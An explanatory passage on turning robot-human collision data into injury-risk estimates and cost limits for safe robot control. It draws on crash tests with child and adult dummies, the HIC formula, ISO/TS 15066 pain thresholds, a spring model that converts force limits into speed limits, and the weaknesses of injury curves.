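Risk curves for cars don't apply to small robots. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into crash-test dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. The robot weighed 60 kilograms, or 133 with a dummy passenger. The child dummy was a metre tall and weighed 15 kilograms, and the adult dummy weighed 81.5.

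They measured blows to the head with the head injury criterion (HIC). Its standard formula is

HIC = max over t₁ and t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5,

where A is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. In the version they used, the two times are at most 15 milliseconds apart. When the robot hit the child dummy's head, HIC was 10 at 1.0 metre per second, 44 at 1.5 and 549 at 3.1. The last of these corresponds to a 14% risk of serious head injury. From 1.5 to 3.1 metres per second, squared speed rises by a factor of 4.3, while HIC rose by a factor of 12.

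The chest tests show why force can be a poor basis for a graded cost. These are the results at 3.1 metres per second.

| Robot's mass | Peak force on the child's chest | Chest compression | Risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg | 1.26 kN | 23.4 mm | 32% |
| 133 kg | 1.27 kN | 27.6 mm | 51% |

The forces were almost identical, but the heavier robot compressed the chest further and the estimated risk was much higher. Paez-Granados and Billard caution that data on chest injuries in young children are scarce. They found no significant risk of serious injury to the child's chest at speeds of 1.5 metres per second or less.

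The adult's main risk was a broken shin, a moderate injury, with a probability of 7.7% at 1.0 metre per second, 14.9% at 1.5 and 33.2% at 3.1. At 3.1 metres per second, or 11 kilometres per hour, Monfort and Mueller's formula would give a designer a 3% risk of serious injury. That may be reasonable for an adult hit by a car, but it is less than a tenth of the risk of chest injury that the crash tests gave for a child hit by a robot.

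Falls complicate any ranking by speed. The child dummy's head hit the ground hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not in 7 of 14 trials, and the adult's did so in one of three. The risk from hitting the ground did not depend clearly on how fast the robot had been going. A slow contact that knocks someone over can therefore be worse than a faster one that doesn't. If f is the probability that a contact causes a fall, and the injuries from the blow and the ground are independent, the overall risk is

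1 − (1 − p_blow)(1 − f × p_ground).

With a 1% risk from the blow, a 20% chance of a fall and a 50% risk from hitting the ground, the total risk is about 11%, nearly all of it from the fall. The crash tests can't measure f, the chance of a fall, because a dummy doesn't try to keep its balance.

### Pain limits for robots at work

In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on the force and pressure that factory robots sharing a space with people may apply to each region of the body. The limits draw partly on experiments that slowly increased the pressure at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). For impacts lasting under half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force or pressure that it allows for slow contact.

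A force limit becomes a speed limit through a simple model of the collision. The moving part of the robot has effective mass m_R, the part of the body it hits has effective mass m_H, and the tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. When the spring is fully compressed, both masses are moving at the same velocity. By then, the energy that has gone into the spring is

½ μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

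and v is the robot's speed relative to the person at impact. A spring that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/2k. If F_max is the force limit, the highest permitted speed is therefore

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

Suppose the force limit is 200 newtons, k is 50,000 newtons per metre, and a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits a body part with an effective mass of 1 kilogram. Then μ is 0.75 kilograms and the robot may move at up to about 1.03 metres per second. If the body part's effective mass is 40 kilograms, μ is 2.8 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.54 metres per second.

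Under the same formula, kinetic energy can be a misleading way to compare robots of different sizes. The child dummy's head in the crash tests weighed 2.7 kilograms. If a robot hits a free head of that mass, μ is 2.4 kilograms for a 20-kilogram robot and 2.7 kilograms for a 200-kilogram one. At the same speed, the heavier robot has ten times the kinetic energy but transfers only about 12% more energy to the head. Paez-Granados and Billard also found in simulations that a robot's mass made little difference to head injuries once it was above 20 kilograms. Mass matters more if the robot pins the person against a wall, which is one reason the specification treats clamping separately from brief impacts.

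These limits mark the onset of pain, which usually comes well before injury. They don't show how much worse a contact gets as the force rises further above the limit, so they suit an indicator cost better than a graded one. A designer could set the cost to one when the estimated force exceeds the limit for the body part involved, and to zero for lighter contacts, such as a robot brushing someone's arm.

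The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 incorporated the specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), limiting power and force is now part of the standard's requirements, while the table of pain thresholds is in an annex that gives guidance only. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls most of the limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from earlier literature. It also reports that the impact threshold at the shoulder muscle was about 272 newtons for a cylinder but 168 for a wedge. A simulator that reports only the total force doesn't distinguish between the two shapes.

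### Objections to putting a number on injury

Risk curves come from recorded accidents, and people are more likely to record an accident if someone was hurt. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting each crash so that the mix of injuries matched national estimates. The published version of their study, which Glantz (2026) attached to a letter to Californian transport officials, lists the number of crashes at each injury level. The correction reduced the share of pedestrians with serious injuries or worse from 56% to about 25%. The national estimates use police-recorded crashes, so they still miss many light contacts, and the curves probably overstate the risk at low speeds.

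Better data are hard to get because ordinary crash records often lack the impact speed. For example, the study of vehicle weight and injury that Glantz's letter criticises noted that the state's records contained no impact speeds.

One check is to repeat a comparison with several curves. With the German formula that Porav and Newman used, the slow policy in the earlier example causes 0.12 expected deaths and the fast policy 0.91. The fast policy is still worse, but by about 8 times instead of 26 times. If a ranking changed from one plausible curve to another, the data would be too weak to show which policy is safer.

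A single curve also hides differences between people. Monfort and Mueller excluded children under 16, and the pain limits come from experiments on healthy adults. A designer can average the risk over the people a robot is likely to meet, but the average may hide a high risk to a small group. In a nursery or a hospital, it makes more sense to use the curve for the most fragile people there, or to set a separate limit for them.

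The AIS covers only physical injury. A delivery robot that rushes at someone and stops a few centimetres away may frighten them badly, yet their injury score is zero. Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety should mean preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort. Researchers can't answer that with an injury estimate, but they can give a CMDP a separate cost for fast, close approaches, with its own limit.

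People can also cause collisions that a robot could not have prevented, for example by running into it while it is standing still. An estimate based on relative speed would still assign these collisions a cost. If they are equally common and severe under every policy, they add the same amount to each total and do little harm to comparisons. But a designer has to allow for them when setting the cost limit, or even a robot that does nothing wrong may exceed it.

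A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode permits contacts without specifying what they would do to a person. If the limit is stated as expected injuries, say one serious injury per million hours, the people who would bear the risk, or a regulator acting for them, can reject it. Some people will object that an injury limit gives a robot permission to injure someone, although the step limit also permits contacts. The objection has more force if engineers treat the permitted number as a target and stop looking for easy ways to go below it. A precise figure can also make a rough estimate look more reliable than it is, so designers should publish the curve and the assumptions about who was hit along with the result.
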